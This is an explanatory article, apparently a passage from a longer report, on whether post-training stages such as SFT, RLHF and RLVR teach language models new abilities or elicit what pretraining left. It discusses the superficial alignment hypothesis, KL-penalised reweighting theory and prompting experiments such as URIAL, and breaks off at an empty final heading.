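# Alignment after pretraining: does it teach language models new tasks or bring out what they already know?

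## What pretraining gives a model and what the later stages are for

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of it. Developers train these models in stages, and the first, pretraining, is usually by far the largest. In pretraining, the network trains on trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code until it predicts well how a text continues. Later stages train it on much smaller collections of data so that it answers questions, follows instructions, solves problems and refuses some requests.

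Researchers disagree about whether the later stages mostly bring out knowledge and skills the model already has after pretraining or add abilities it lacked. The answer would help developers decide where to spend money, and would help determine whether a model that has learned to refuse a request still has the knowledge to fulfil it.

### What next-token prediction leaves behind

The network learns to predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in a training text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that comes next. Developers can use text on this scale because nobody has to label it. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the usual mixture as a crawl of the public web supplemented with code repositories, digitised books,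 scientific papers and encyclopedias. Web crawl makes up 85.3% of Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens.

As pretraining reduces a model's prediction error, the model accumulates facts, languages and procedures. If it puts most of its probability on "Canberra" after the words "The capital of Australia is", it has in some form stored a fact. Predicting a page in Finnish requires Finnish grammar, and predicting the last line of a worked algebra problem requires the algebra, or at least something that does the same job. Pretraining does not teach a habit of answering, because an answer is only one of the ways a text can continue after a question. On the web, the next exam question, a joke or the page footer may come next instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made this point about GPT-3, OpenAI's large model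 of 2020, noting that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

A base model is a model that has been through pretraining only. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how a base model and a further-trained version of it responded to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both gave George W. Bush as the answer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base went on to name the governor of Florida, then produced dated fragments about an executive order and a gambling law, a stray search query on plant breeders' rights, and a note on the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, replied in two sentences that Bush was president and when his terms began and ended.

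A base model may not state the fact at all if it is given a request instead of a half-finished sentence. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, given the prompt "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", might well begin writing similar phrases. A hypothetical output is "Please explain gravity to a six-year-old", then "Please explain where rain comes from to a six-year-old". This is quite a good prediction, since such requests often appear in lists. Suppose the user instead puts three other requests first, each followed by a short explanation for children, and the moon landing last. The most likely next token is now the start of an explanation, even though the weights have not changed, because every earlier request in the text is followed by one.

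Putting examples of a task in the prompt is called few-shot prompting. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 further to produce InstructGPT, and their labellers preferred its outputs to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. When GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, they still preferred InstructGPT's outputs in 71% of comparisons. The examples in the prompt closed some of the gap, but much of it remained.

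Base models also differ in how often they continue the text of a question instead of answering it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 competition mathematics questions and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each output answered the question or continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate, which rose when the researchers put the question in a template, a fixed text that presents it as part of an exchange between a user and an assistant. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models answered 100% of the questions without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained them on questions joined to their answers, but could not confirm it. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) gives a similar explanation for why phi-1.5, a small model, could follow simple instructions without further training: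 its pretraining text included synthetic textbooks with exercises and solutions. However, phi-1.5 typically did not stop where it should. Whether a base model answers questions therefore depends partly on its pretraining text, and a developer can instill some of this habit before post-training.

### The later stages

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on selected data, usually with a lower learning rate, which makes each change to the weights smaller. *ReMiT* (2026) characterises the stage by a move from general web text towards a better mixture with more code, science and reasoning, and by a fall in the learning rate from its plateau to nearly zero. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as strengthening particular capabilities, such as mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long texts, while maintaining the model's general competence.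 *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that mid-training has no widely agreed definition, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it broadly as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 is a convenient case because the institute released the data and intermediate models from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training for 100 billion, less than 2% of that. The team included instructions and written-out reasoning in the mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training. After a further stage of training on long documents, they released the model as Olmo 3 Base. Many "base" models have been through similar mid-training, so anyone who starts a comparison from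 one of them credits pretraining with whatever the model learned in mid-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is normally the first stage of post-training proper. Its data are prompts paired with the responses the model should give. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, with responses from a team of some 40 contractors. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

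loss(θ) = −E[log p(y | x; θ)],

where x is a prompt, y the response that goes with it, θ the weights of the model, and E the average over the collection. This is next-token prediction again, now on the tokens of the response. Lambert describes the job of the stage as teaching format and laying the base for instruction-following. The formula itself is more general than that. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that it places no restriction on where the responses come from. People can write them, but a search procedure can also find them, or a stronger model generate them, and in those cases the data may hold behaviour that the base model would rarely or never have produced.

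Preference training works from comparisons. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it has two steps. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and trained a reward model to predict the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. For a pair in which the labeller preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻, its loss is

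−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other. In the second step the language model wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same goal without a separate reward model, by adjusting the language model directly on the pairs.

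Unlike SFT, preference tuning grades a whole response and shows the model which responses to avoid as well as which to imitate. Lambert sees the stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to write down, with a smaller gain in capability. Ettinger and colleagues go further, claiming that their preference pairs extended the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could provide.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with a set of tests. The model samples answers, the program checks them, and training makes the ones that passed more likely. RLVR doesn't need worked solutions, so the methods for solving the problems have to come from the model's own samples. According to Lambert, the name dates from the Tülu 3 project in autumn 2024, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1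 made the method famous. Developers use it to improve performance in fields where answers are easy to check. The Olmo 3 team extended it from mathematics to code and general chat.

This order is customary, but developers don't always follow it. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released stages of several open models. Apertus 1.5 8B went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. RL-Zero, a version of Olmo 3, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT.

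### Post hoc alignment

Post hoc alignment means using these methods to make a finished base model do what people want. The alternative is to change the pretraining data, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effects can last through post-training.

"What people want" has two parts. Ouyang and colleagues speak of explicit intentions, such as the instruction a user has typed, and implicit ones: that the model stay truthful and avoid biased, toxic or otherwise harmful output. In practice post hoc alignment has to get the model to carry out the tasks people set it, and also to decline or avoid what they do not want. (Whose wants these are is a question of its own. Ouyang and colleagues say plainly that they aligned GPT-3 to a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and make no claim about human values at large.)

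OpenAI warned in its announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse, because it will follow harmful instructions too. The remedy is to train the model to refuse some of these, but OpenAI called doing so reliably an open research problem.

### Four things inside "a task"

Whether post-training teaches a model new tasks has no single answer, because the word "task" covers too much. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) formally defines a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring function that grades each input-output pair. This definition is sensible for measurement, but the score is a single number, and a model can score poorly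 for quite different reasons.

Take the question "How many hours does sunlight take to reach Neptune? Finish with a single number." The answer is about 4.2.

| Component | What this question requires | What the output may look like without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | A bare number at the end, where the grading program reads it | A correct explanation that scores zero |
| Facts | Neptune's distance from the Sun (about 4.5 billion km) and the speed of light (about 300,000 km per second) | Sound arithmetic on a wrong distance |
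| Skills | Dividing one by the other and converting seconds to hours | The right distance and speed, and a wrong result |
| Disposition | A tendency to use those facts and skills when somebody asks | Another quiz question, a refusal, or a guess where the model could have calculated |

Refusal belongs almost entirely in the last row. Learning to decline a request changes how a model responds to it, but the refusal alone is not evidence that the model has lost the knowledge needed to answer.

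Liu and colleagues showed how much format and disposition can change a model's mathematics score. They tested one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five mathematics benchmarks with different text around the questions. It averaged 38.2% with no template, 23.8% with four worked examples in the prompt (the usual way to test a base model), and 0.0% with the template from DeepSeek's work on R1. The weights were the same each time, so the stored facts and skills were too. If someone had tested the model only with the R1 template, trained it a little, and then found it scoring 38%, the training would have seemed to teach it mathematics from scratch.

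InstructGPT is a less clear case. On requests where the output should contain only information from the input, such as summaries, Ouyang and colleagues found invented material in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. This improvement didn't require new facts, because the input contained all of them. InstructGPT may have become more inclined to stick to the input, or it may partly have become better at reading it, and the percentages aren't enough to tell which.

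The rows of the table overlap. Writing out intermediate steps can determine whether a model gets a long calculation right, even though it looks like a matter of format. Lambert argues against treating style as trivial because the long chains of reasoning in recent models are a style of output, and the models' performance depends on them.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis and the opposing claim

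The best-known statement of the view that post-training adds little comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only trains it to pick the right "subdistribution of formats" for responding to users. Pretraining text includes forum threads, news stories, exam papers and helpful replies, and on this view alignment picks out the helpful replies. Zhou and colleagues inferred a testable corollary, that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

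In the table's terms, the hypothesis attributes facts and skills to pretraining and format to alignment. It doesn't explicitly cover disposition. Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" lack definitions, and that this has let supporters and critics argue about different claims. Supporters have variously cited how few examples adaptation takes, how few weights it has to change, or how much a good prompt achieves by itself. Critics have taken the hypothesis to imply that performance should level off after very little training, and have shown tasks on which it keeps rising.

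The opposing claim is that post-training adds abilities. Lambert, who calls the hypothesis wrong, points out that a base model can learn to write out full chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. But he also thinks that base models have a great deal of latent ability and that much of post-training is extracting it. He gives the example of the institute's small model OLMoE Instruct, whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers revised only the post-training. He objects to the word "superficial" and to the inference that a few thousand examples of good style would be enough.

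The disagreement is partly about scale. OpenAI argued in 2022 that RLHF "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so had limited ability to teach anything new. That premise seems to be weakening. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million spent pretraining its base model, and he expects the share to keep growing. He thinks the claim that post-training only extracts what is already there will probably hold for recipes that use little compute and fail for the most compute-intensive ones. Neither argument is conclusive, because a short training run can teach a new fact and a very long one can be spent entirely on making an existing behaviour reliable.

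Whether alignment teaches a model new tasks depends on what counts as new. Eliciting a behaviour means making it reliable when the base model could already produce it within a stated budget of prompts, samples or search. Teaching means adding a behaviour the model could not produce within that budget. Li and Liu explain that the budget is essential because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to practically any string of tokens. With unlimited sampling, the base model could produce almost anything, so no training would count as teaching. They call the set of behaviours within practical reach the model's accessible support.

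It is also hard to know what the base model saw in pretraining. In the Interconnects newsletter post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert accepts that post-training can teach skills but says the hardest part is telling when a skill is entirely new, so it is often safer to assume the model saw it in pretraining. Most studies of RLVR cannot check this because they start from models whose developers have not published the pretraining data. For this reason, the Olmo 3 team built RL-Zero on a base model with public data and removed any reinforcement learning problems that overlapped with data from the earlier stages.

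## Theory: when further training can only reweight what the model already does

Mathematics can settle part of this dispute without experiments. If a training method only changes how often a model gives responses it could already give, its limits follow from the model's starting probabilities. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the starting model works this way in its idealised form, and several groups have used that fact to argue that post-training mostly brings out what models already know. But real training departs from the idealised form in ways that matter.

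### The best model under a penalty

The reinforcement learning step for InstructGPT rewarded good responses and charged the model for drifting away from its starting point, and many later methods do the same. For a single prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

J(q) = Σ q(y|x) R(x,y) − β Σ q(y|x) log[q(y|x) / p0(y|x)],

where both sums run over every possible response y. The starting model gives response y with probability p0(y|x), and the trained model gives it with probability q(y|x). R(x,y) is the reward, which in RLVR is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p0 and is zero when the two are the same. The number β sets the price of moving. (The starting model is often a base model, but it was an SFT model in the case of InstructGPT. The argument then concerns what reinforcement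 learning adds to SFT.)

The probabilities q(y|x) have to sum to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of that constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each q(y|x) is zero:

R(x,y) − β(log[q(y|x) / p0(y|x)] + 1) − λ = 0.

Solving for q gives

q(y|x) = p0(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) collects everything that is the same for all responses and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best possible trained model therefore keeps the starting distribution and multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Physicists know this expression as the Boltzmann distribution, with −R as the energy and β as the temperature, which is why Li and Liu call their account a free-energy perspective.

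Z(x) cancels when we compare two responses a and b to the same prompt:

q(a|x) / q(b|x) = [p0(a|x) / p0(b|x)] × exp([R(x,a) − R(x,b)]/β).

Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer with probability 0.001 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.5. The correct answer is then 0.002 times as likely as the wrong one. With a reward gap of 1 and β at 0.1, the exponential factor is about 22,000, so after training the correct answer is about 44 times as likely as the wrong one. If all the other answers are wrong too, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.1% to about 96%. A benchmark that takes one answer per problem would show the model going from usually failing to usually succeeding, although it could already produce the answer before training.

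If the correct answer starts at one in a billion, the same factor leaves it about 0.00004 times as likely as the wrong one, which is still far too rare to see. The outcome depends heavily on β:

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Correct vs wrong, starting at 0.001 | Correct vs wrong, starting at one in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.3 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 44 | 0.00004 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 970,000 | 0.97 |

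A rare answer becomes more likely than a common one once the reward gap divided by β exceeds the logarithm of the odds against it. Li and Liu note that behaviour can seem to change suddenly at this threshold. As the bottom row shows, a weak enough penalty would, in theory, make even the one-in-a-billion answer as likely as the wrong one.

### Finding the optimum by sampling

The formula describes the best distribution, but a training run must find it by sampling. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for RLVR, draws a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average, and there is nothing to reinforce. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) notes that groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong also give a weak signal.

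If each sample has a success probability of 0.001, a group of 16 samples has a 1 − 0.999¹⁶ chance, or about 1.6%, of containing at least one success. A run that returned to the problem 100 times would have roughly an 80% chance of seeing a success, even if the model had not improved. If the success probability were one in a billion, it would take some 60 million groups on average to see one. The optimum for β = 0.05 gives that answer a good deal of probability, but the training algorithm would almost certainly never sample the answer and so never reward it.

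Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a version of this for a simplified language model in which only the final layer learns and each prompt has exactly one correct response. If the base model gives that response with probability α, the number of reward evaluations needed in training grows in proportion to 1/α. Random guessing produces the correct response with probability k^−N if the response has N tokens and there are k choices for each. If the base model does no better than guessing, the number of evaluations can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the response. They also proved that, in the worst case, no other algorithm limited to the base model and a reward for the final answer does much better. The worst case may be harder than ordinary mathematics problems, but the dependence on α matches the simple calculation above.

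### The invisible leash

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known statement of the reweighting argument. Its first theorem is that RLVR cannot add to a model's support, the set of correct responses to which the model gives a probability above zero. RLVR updates the model only on responses it has sampled. A response with probability zero is never sampled, so it never earns a reward, and its probability stays at zero. A corollary is that the trained model cannot beat its base on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, as k grows without limit.

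This theorem hardly constrains real models, because they give practically every string of tokens some probability. The softmax function, which turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, exponentiates each score, and an exponential is never zero. Even a model that can barely add therefore has a proof of Fermat's last theorem in its support. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and count a correct response as part of the empirical support only if its probability is above a small threshold ε, such as one in ten thousand.

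With a threshold, the claim becomes one of degree. Wu and colleagues bound the probability that a single update can give to any correct response from the low-probability tail. With β as defined above (theirs is the reciprocal), the bound is

γ + (1 − γ) exp(1/β) (τ + √(2δ)),

where γ is the share of probability that the update takes from a separate exploration distribution, τ is the cut-off for the tail, and δ limits how far the model has already moved from its base in KL divergence. Take no exploration, a cut-off of one in ten thousand, and δ = 0.001. With a heavy penalty, β = 1, the bound is about 12%. With β = 0.1, it comes to nearly 1,000, and since no probability exceeds 1 anyway, it rules nothing out. The leash is short when the penalty is strong, as Wu and colleagues say it typically is in practice.

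The paper's revised version softens part of the case. The original had a theorem that any RLVR update reduces the entropy of a model's outputs, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. The revision gives a counterexample in which a model chooses between two answers, giving the wrong one 90% of the time and the right one 10%. Multiplying the right answer's weight by nine makes each answer 50% likely, which raises the entropy. The revision also proves that exact reweighting never lowers expected pass@k for any k, because every correct answer gains by the same factor. In the paper's experiments, however, trained models lost more problems than they gained at large k. The reweighting formula cannot explain those losses, so they must come from how actual training departs from it. Perhaps some correct solutions were never sampled while others were being reinforced.

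### Accessible support and four regimes

Li and Liu's accessible support is broader than a probability threshold, because its budget covers sampling, decoding, search, optimisation and distance from the base model. They offer it as a way to diagnose claims about post-training, but give no single method for measuring it. They distinguish four regimes by where the desired behaviour lies before training.

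| Regime | What the base model does | What further training needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling | Examples or preferences that favour it |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but often enough in many samples | A reward or checker that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Fails at a run of improbable intermediate steps | Search, rewards for steps, tools or interaction with an environment |
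| Unsupported | Does not produce it at all | New data, more pretraining or a different architecture |

Much of format, style and instruction-following belongs in the top row, where SFT and preference training often have much the same effect. The answer with base probability 0.001 is a case of tail reweighting. Li and Liu think people are especially likely to mistake this regime for teaching because the benchmark gains can be large. They suggest checking whether the base model already succeeds when given more samples.

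Barrier-crossing is harder to separate from tail reweighting, since a long solution is also a low-probability string. In practice, keeping good partial solutions helps with barrier-crossing, but sampling more full solutions does not. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's simplified model, suppose a response has 20 tokens with 10 choices for each. If the only feedback is whether the finished response is right, a learner needs on the order of 10²⁰ attempts in the worst case. If a checker confirms each token, the learner can retry a wrong token without starting over, and the number of attempts falls to the order of 20 × 10. Reinforcement learning then gets past the base model's barrier. But the proof assumes a checker with access to the correct response token by token, which provides far more information than a final mark, and real graders of reasoning steps are less reliable.

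Li and Liu say that in the unsupported regime, the base model gives the behaviour zero probability. A softmax gives every output some probability, so strictly speaking no behaviour belongs in this category, and it makes more sense as a limiting case. A company's unpublished staff list is a reasonable example. The model could produce the right names by chance, but it wouldn't in any realistic number of samples, so a reward for the finished list would have no correct output to reinforce.

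### Coverage: what pretraining has to leave behind

If post-training depends on what the base model can reach, a developer would like to know how pretraining extends that reach. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this through a quantity they call the coverage profile. Let π be a distribution of good responses. The profile is

Cov_N = Pr[π(y|x) / p0(y|x) ≥ N], with y drawn from π.

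Cov_N is the share of good responses whose probability the pretrained model underestimates by a factor of N or more, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues apply it to Best-of-N, a method that draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The method's shortfall in reward, compared with π, rises and falls with Cov_N, so good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work. For reinforcement learning methods like GRPO, they write only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary, and that this is less well understood.

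Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p0 over the training text, but a model with poor cross-entropy can still have good coverage. If one response in a thousand is of a rare kind, a training set of 500 responses has about a 61% chance of containing none of them. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives the rare kind probability zero. Its expected cross-entropy is infinite, because −log 0 is infinite, yet it leaves only one response in a thousand uncovered. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Chen and colleagues trained small models on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data kept improving while coverage got worse at some points.

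The main theorem is more encouraging for pretraining. It shows that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than the cross-entropy would suggest, and faster still for larger N. The cross-entropy error over a whole response can grow in proportion to the response's length, but coverage is largely unaffected by length. All of this assumes that the pretraining data contain good responses to the task with some minimum probability. For example, if the data give a correct response 10% of the time and the model has a coverage failure of 1% at N/10, Best-of-N has an error of about 10%.

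These results support a weaker claim than the superficial alignment hypothesis. They imply that what post-training can achieve depends on pretraining, but not that post-training adds only format and style. They also explain why two base models with similar losses can respond differently to the same post-training.

### Where the argument gives way

Any claim about accessible support depends on a sampling budget, and no budget is uniquely correct. An answer with base probability 0.001 turns up in 16 samples 1.6% of the time, in 1,000 samples 63% of the time, and in 10,000 samples almost always. Someone who allows 16 samples will say that training taught the model to solve the problem, while someone who allows 10,000 will say that it elicited a solution, even though they agree on the facts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore defines "effective" support relative to the decoding method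 and the compute available. Even a large budget leaves some doubt. Wu and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a success probability as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

A more serious gap is that the formula treats each prompt separately and compares the final model with a fixed starting point. In practice, all prompts share one set of weights, and each update changes the distribution from which the next samples come. Suppose a problem has 30 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. But it solves two-step problems a quarter of the time, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. If practice on short problems raises its reliability to 90% per step, and the improvement carries over, its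 chance of solving the long problem rises to about 4%. About half of all groups of 16 samples would then contain a success, even though the model was never rewarded for solving the long problem.

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They fixed the part that carries out single steps to be always right, so the model had to learn which step to apply when. Rewarded only for the final result, it learned short chains of steps, but beyond a critical length the training signal at the start was exponentially weak. Training on a mixture of lengths solved the problem if each was not much longer than the one before, because progress on easier problems made slightly harder ones learnable. Nobody had to schedule the problems in order. Large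 gaps between lengths led to long plateaus followed by sudden jumps.

They saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers. The models improved steadily when the training problems covered a smooth range of digit counts, but with only a few widely spaced digit counts, the models went long periods without improving on the harder problems, and sometimes never improved on them.

This affects how much the reweighting argument can prove. Even if the base model is allowed as many samples as the entire training run drew, it might still fail to solve the 30-step problem, because repeated sampling from an unchanged model never benefits from the easier problems along the way. In that case, the run has taught the model to solve the problem, by the definition of teaching used here. A defender of the reweighting argument can reply that the base model could already do the single steps.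 That is true, but it shifts the question from whole solutions to the skills that make them up, and having the skills isn't always enough. Qu trained small models that performed every single step reliably, but reinforcement learning still failed when no complete solution ever appeared among the samples. A modest amount of supervised training on combining the steps gave reinforcement learning something to reinforce, which led to substantial gains.

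The penalty is also optional. Wu and colleagues cite several RLVR recipes that drop it, including DAPO, and extend their argument to this case. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base distribution with the wrong answers removed. If the only two correct solutions had base probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001, they would end at 0.9 and 0.1, so the base model would still determine which one dominates. With no penalty at all, however, every distribution over correct answers earns the full reward, including one that always picks the rarer solution. The formula then no longer determines which distribution training reaches. That depends on the samples training draws and on how the network generalises, both of which the base model influences.

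These limits on sampling don't apply to SFT, because its responses can come from outside the model. A solution with a base probability of one in a billion has a loss of about 21 (the negative natural logarithm of its probability), which training can reduce like any other loss. Huang and colleagues also found in their theory that SFT on solutions that included the intermediate steps got past the length at which reinforcement learning from final rewards stalled.

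This is why Li and Liu object to treating SFT as imitation that only elicits existing behaviour and reinforcement learning as discovery that teaches new behaviour. SFT on a model's own correct samples and reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model both mostly elicit what the model can already do. Either method can teach if something else, such as search or a stronger model's solutions, brings new behaviour within range. Comparisons of the two can easily be unfair for the same reason. If reinforcement learning has a checker that finds rare successes while SFT has only ordinary demonstrations, reinforcement learning may score better because of the checker. Li and Liu recommend comparing reinforcement learning with SFT on samples selected by the same checker.

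## Experiments that leave the base model's weights unchanged

Theory alone cannot settle how much a real base model can already do. Experiments can test this by freezing the model's weights and changing only the text in front of the question or the rule for drawing the response. If the model then performs like its post-trained version, post-training did not have to teach it the behaviour. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call this the inference-control view of superficial alignment. The argument assumes that neither the prompt nor the rule supplied the missing ability. If the model fails, it may still have the ability, because researchers may not have found the right prompt.

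### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first looked at where an aligned model and its base model would choose different tokens. They had the aligned model answer a question by always taking its most probable token. At each position in the response, they gave the base model the question and the aligned model's preceding tokens, then ranked the base model's candidates for the next token by probability. They called a position unshifted if the aligned model's token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

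For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7% of token positions in answers to 1,000 questions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal. Across three pairs of models of this size, 5% to 8% of positions were shifted. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Facts were mostly at unshifted positions. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the base model's predictions matched the chat model's for the breed's name, weight and length.

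These percentages make the difference look smaller than it is. At 7.8%, a 250-token response has about 20 shifted tokens, and a single "sorry" near the start can turn an answer into a refusal. The base model also never had to continue its own text, because it was given the aligned model's text at every position. The two models agreed more as the response went on. Lin and colleagues took this as further evidence that alignment is superficial, but the base model also had more of the aligned model's writing to imitate at later positions. The comparison shows that a base model can continue a good response, which is easier than producing one from the start.

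### URIAL

Lin and colleagues built URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt placed before every question, to test whether base models could write good responses without further training. The prompt first describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant that may decline some controversial topics, then gives three sample exchanges. In one, a user asks how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests talking to someone or going to the authorities. The other two are about how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and about common types of renewable energy. The researchers wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, numbered points where appropriate and a short closing paragraph.

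They tested the prompt on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 graded the responses to 800 ordinary ones for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the responses to 200 harmful ones for safety. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Base model | Question in a plain template | With URIAL | Aligned version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
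| Mistral-7b | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt closed most of the gap for the weakest base model and put the other two ahead of their aligned versions. Safety changed most, with Llama-2-70b going from 1.50 to 4.96, against 5.00 for its chat version. The prompt contained only one refusal, so this base model needed very little prompting to start declining harmful requests. The style of the examples seems to have mattered more than their relevance to the question, since Llama-2-7b averaged only 3.72 when the researchers gave it examples that resembled each question, retrieved from a pool of 800,000.

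Lin and colleagues wrote that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need post-training. In their breakdown, the open models trailed OpenAI's on code and mathematics, with or without URIAL.

### Where prompting falls short

URIAL's results did not carry over well to other models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* MT-Bench is an established benchmark that asks a question and then a follow-up, and scores each response out of 10. OpenAI gave the researchers access to the base model of GPT-4.

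| Model | URIAL, first question | URIAL, follow-up | Post-trained, first question | Post-trained, follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

On the first question, URIAL beat the official post-trained version only for Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had already used. Its follow-up scores were much worse, partly because all the examples in its prompt are single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for its post-trained version.

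Adding more examples to the prompt helped only up to a point. With examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality exchanges, first-question scores on MT-Bench levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, although Llama-3.1-8B's context window could fit more than 200. Choosing the examples carefully worked better. Adding three selected examples raised that model's score from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 after post-training. But the researchers selected them by their effect on MT-Bench scores, so the prompt was partly fitted to the test.

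They then compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same examples. On first questions, prompting worked better for Llama-3.1-8B with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best score. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods were about equal up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. On follow-up questions, fine-tuning did clearly better for both models, while adding more single-exchange examples to the prompt pushed the score below that of the base model with no examples.

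The models more likely learned to hold a conversation in pretraining than in fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning examples were also single exchanges and never showed how to handle a follow-up. The prompt probably interfered with this ability by getting the models to copy one-turn responses. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing, as was Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score of zero under the R1 template.

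Some of the apparent effect of URIAL came from the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues always chose the most probable token, with a penalty on repetition. Under the same settings, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Under more random settings, the base model did much worse, but the post-trained version hardly changed. So one effect of post-training was to make good responses reliable under ordinary sampling, which is eliciting in the sense used here.

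### What the prompt supplies

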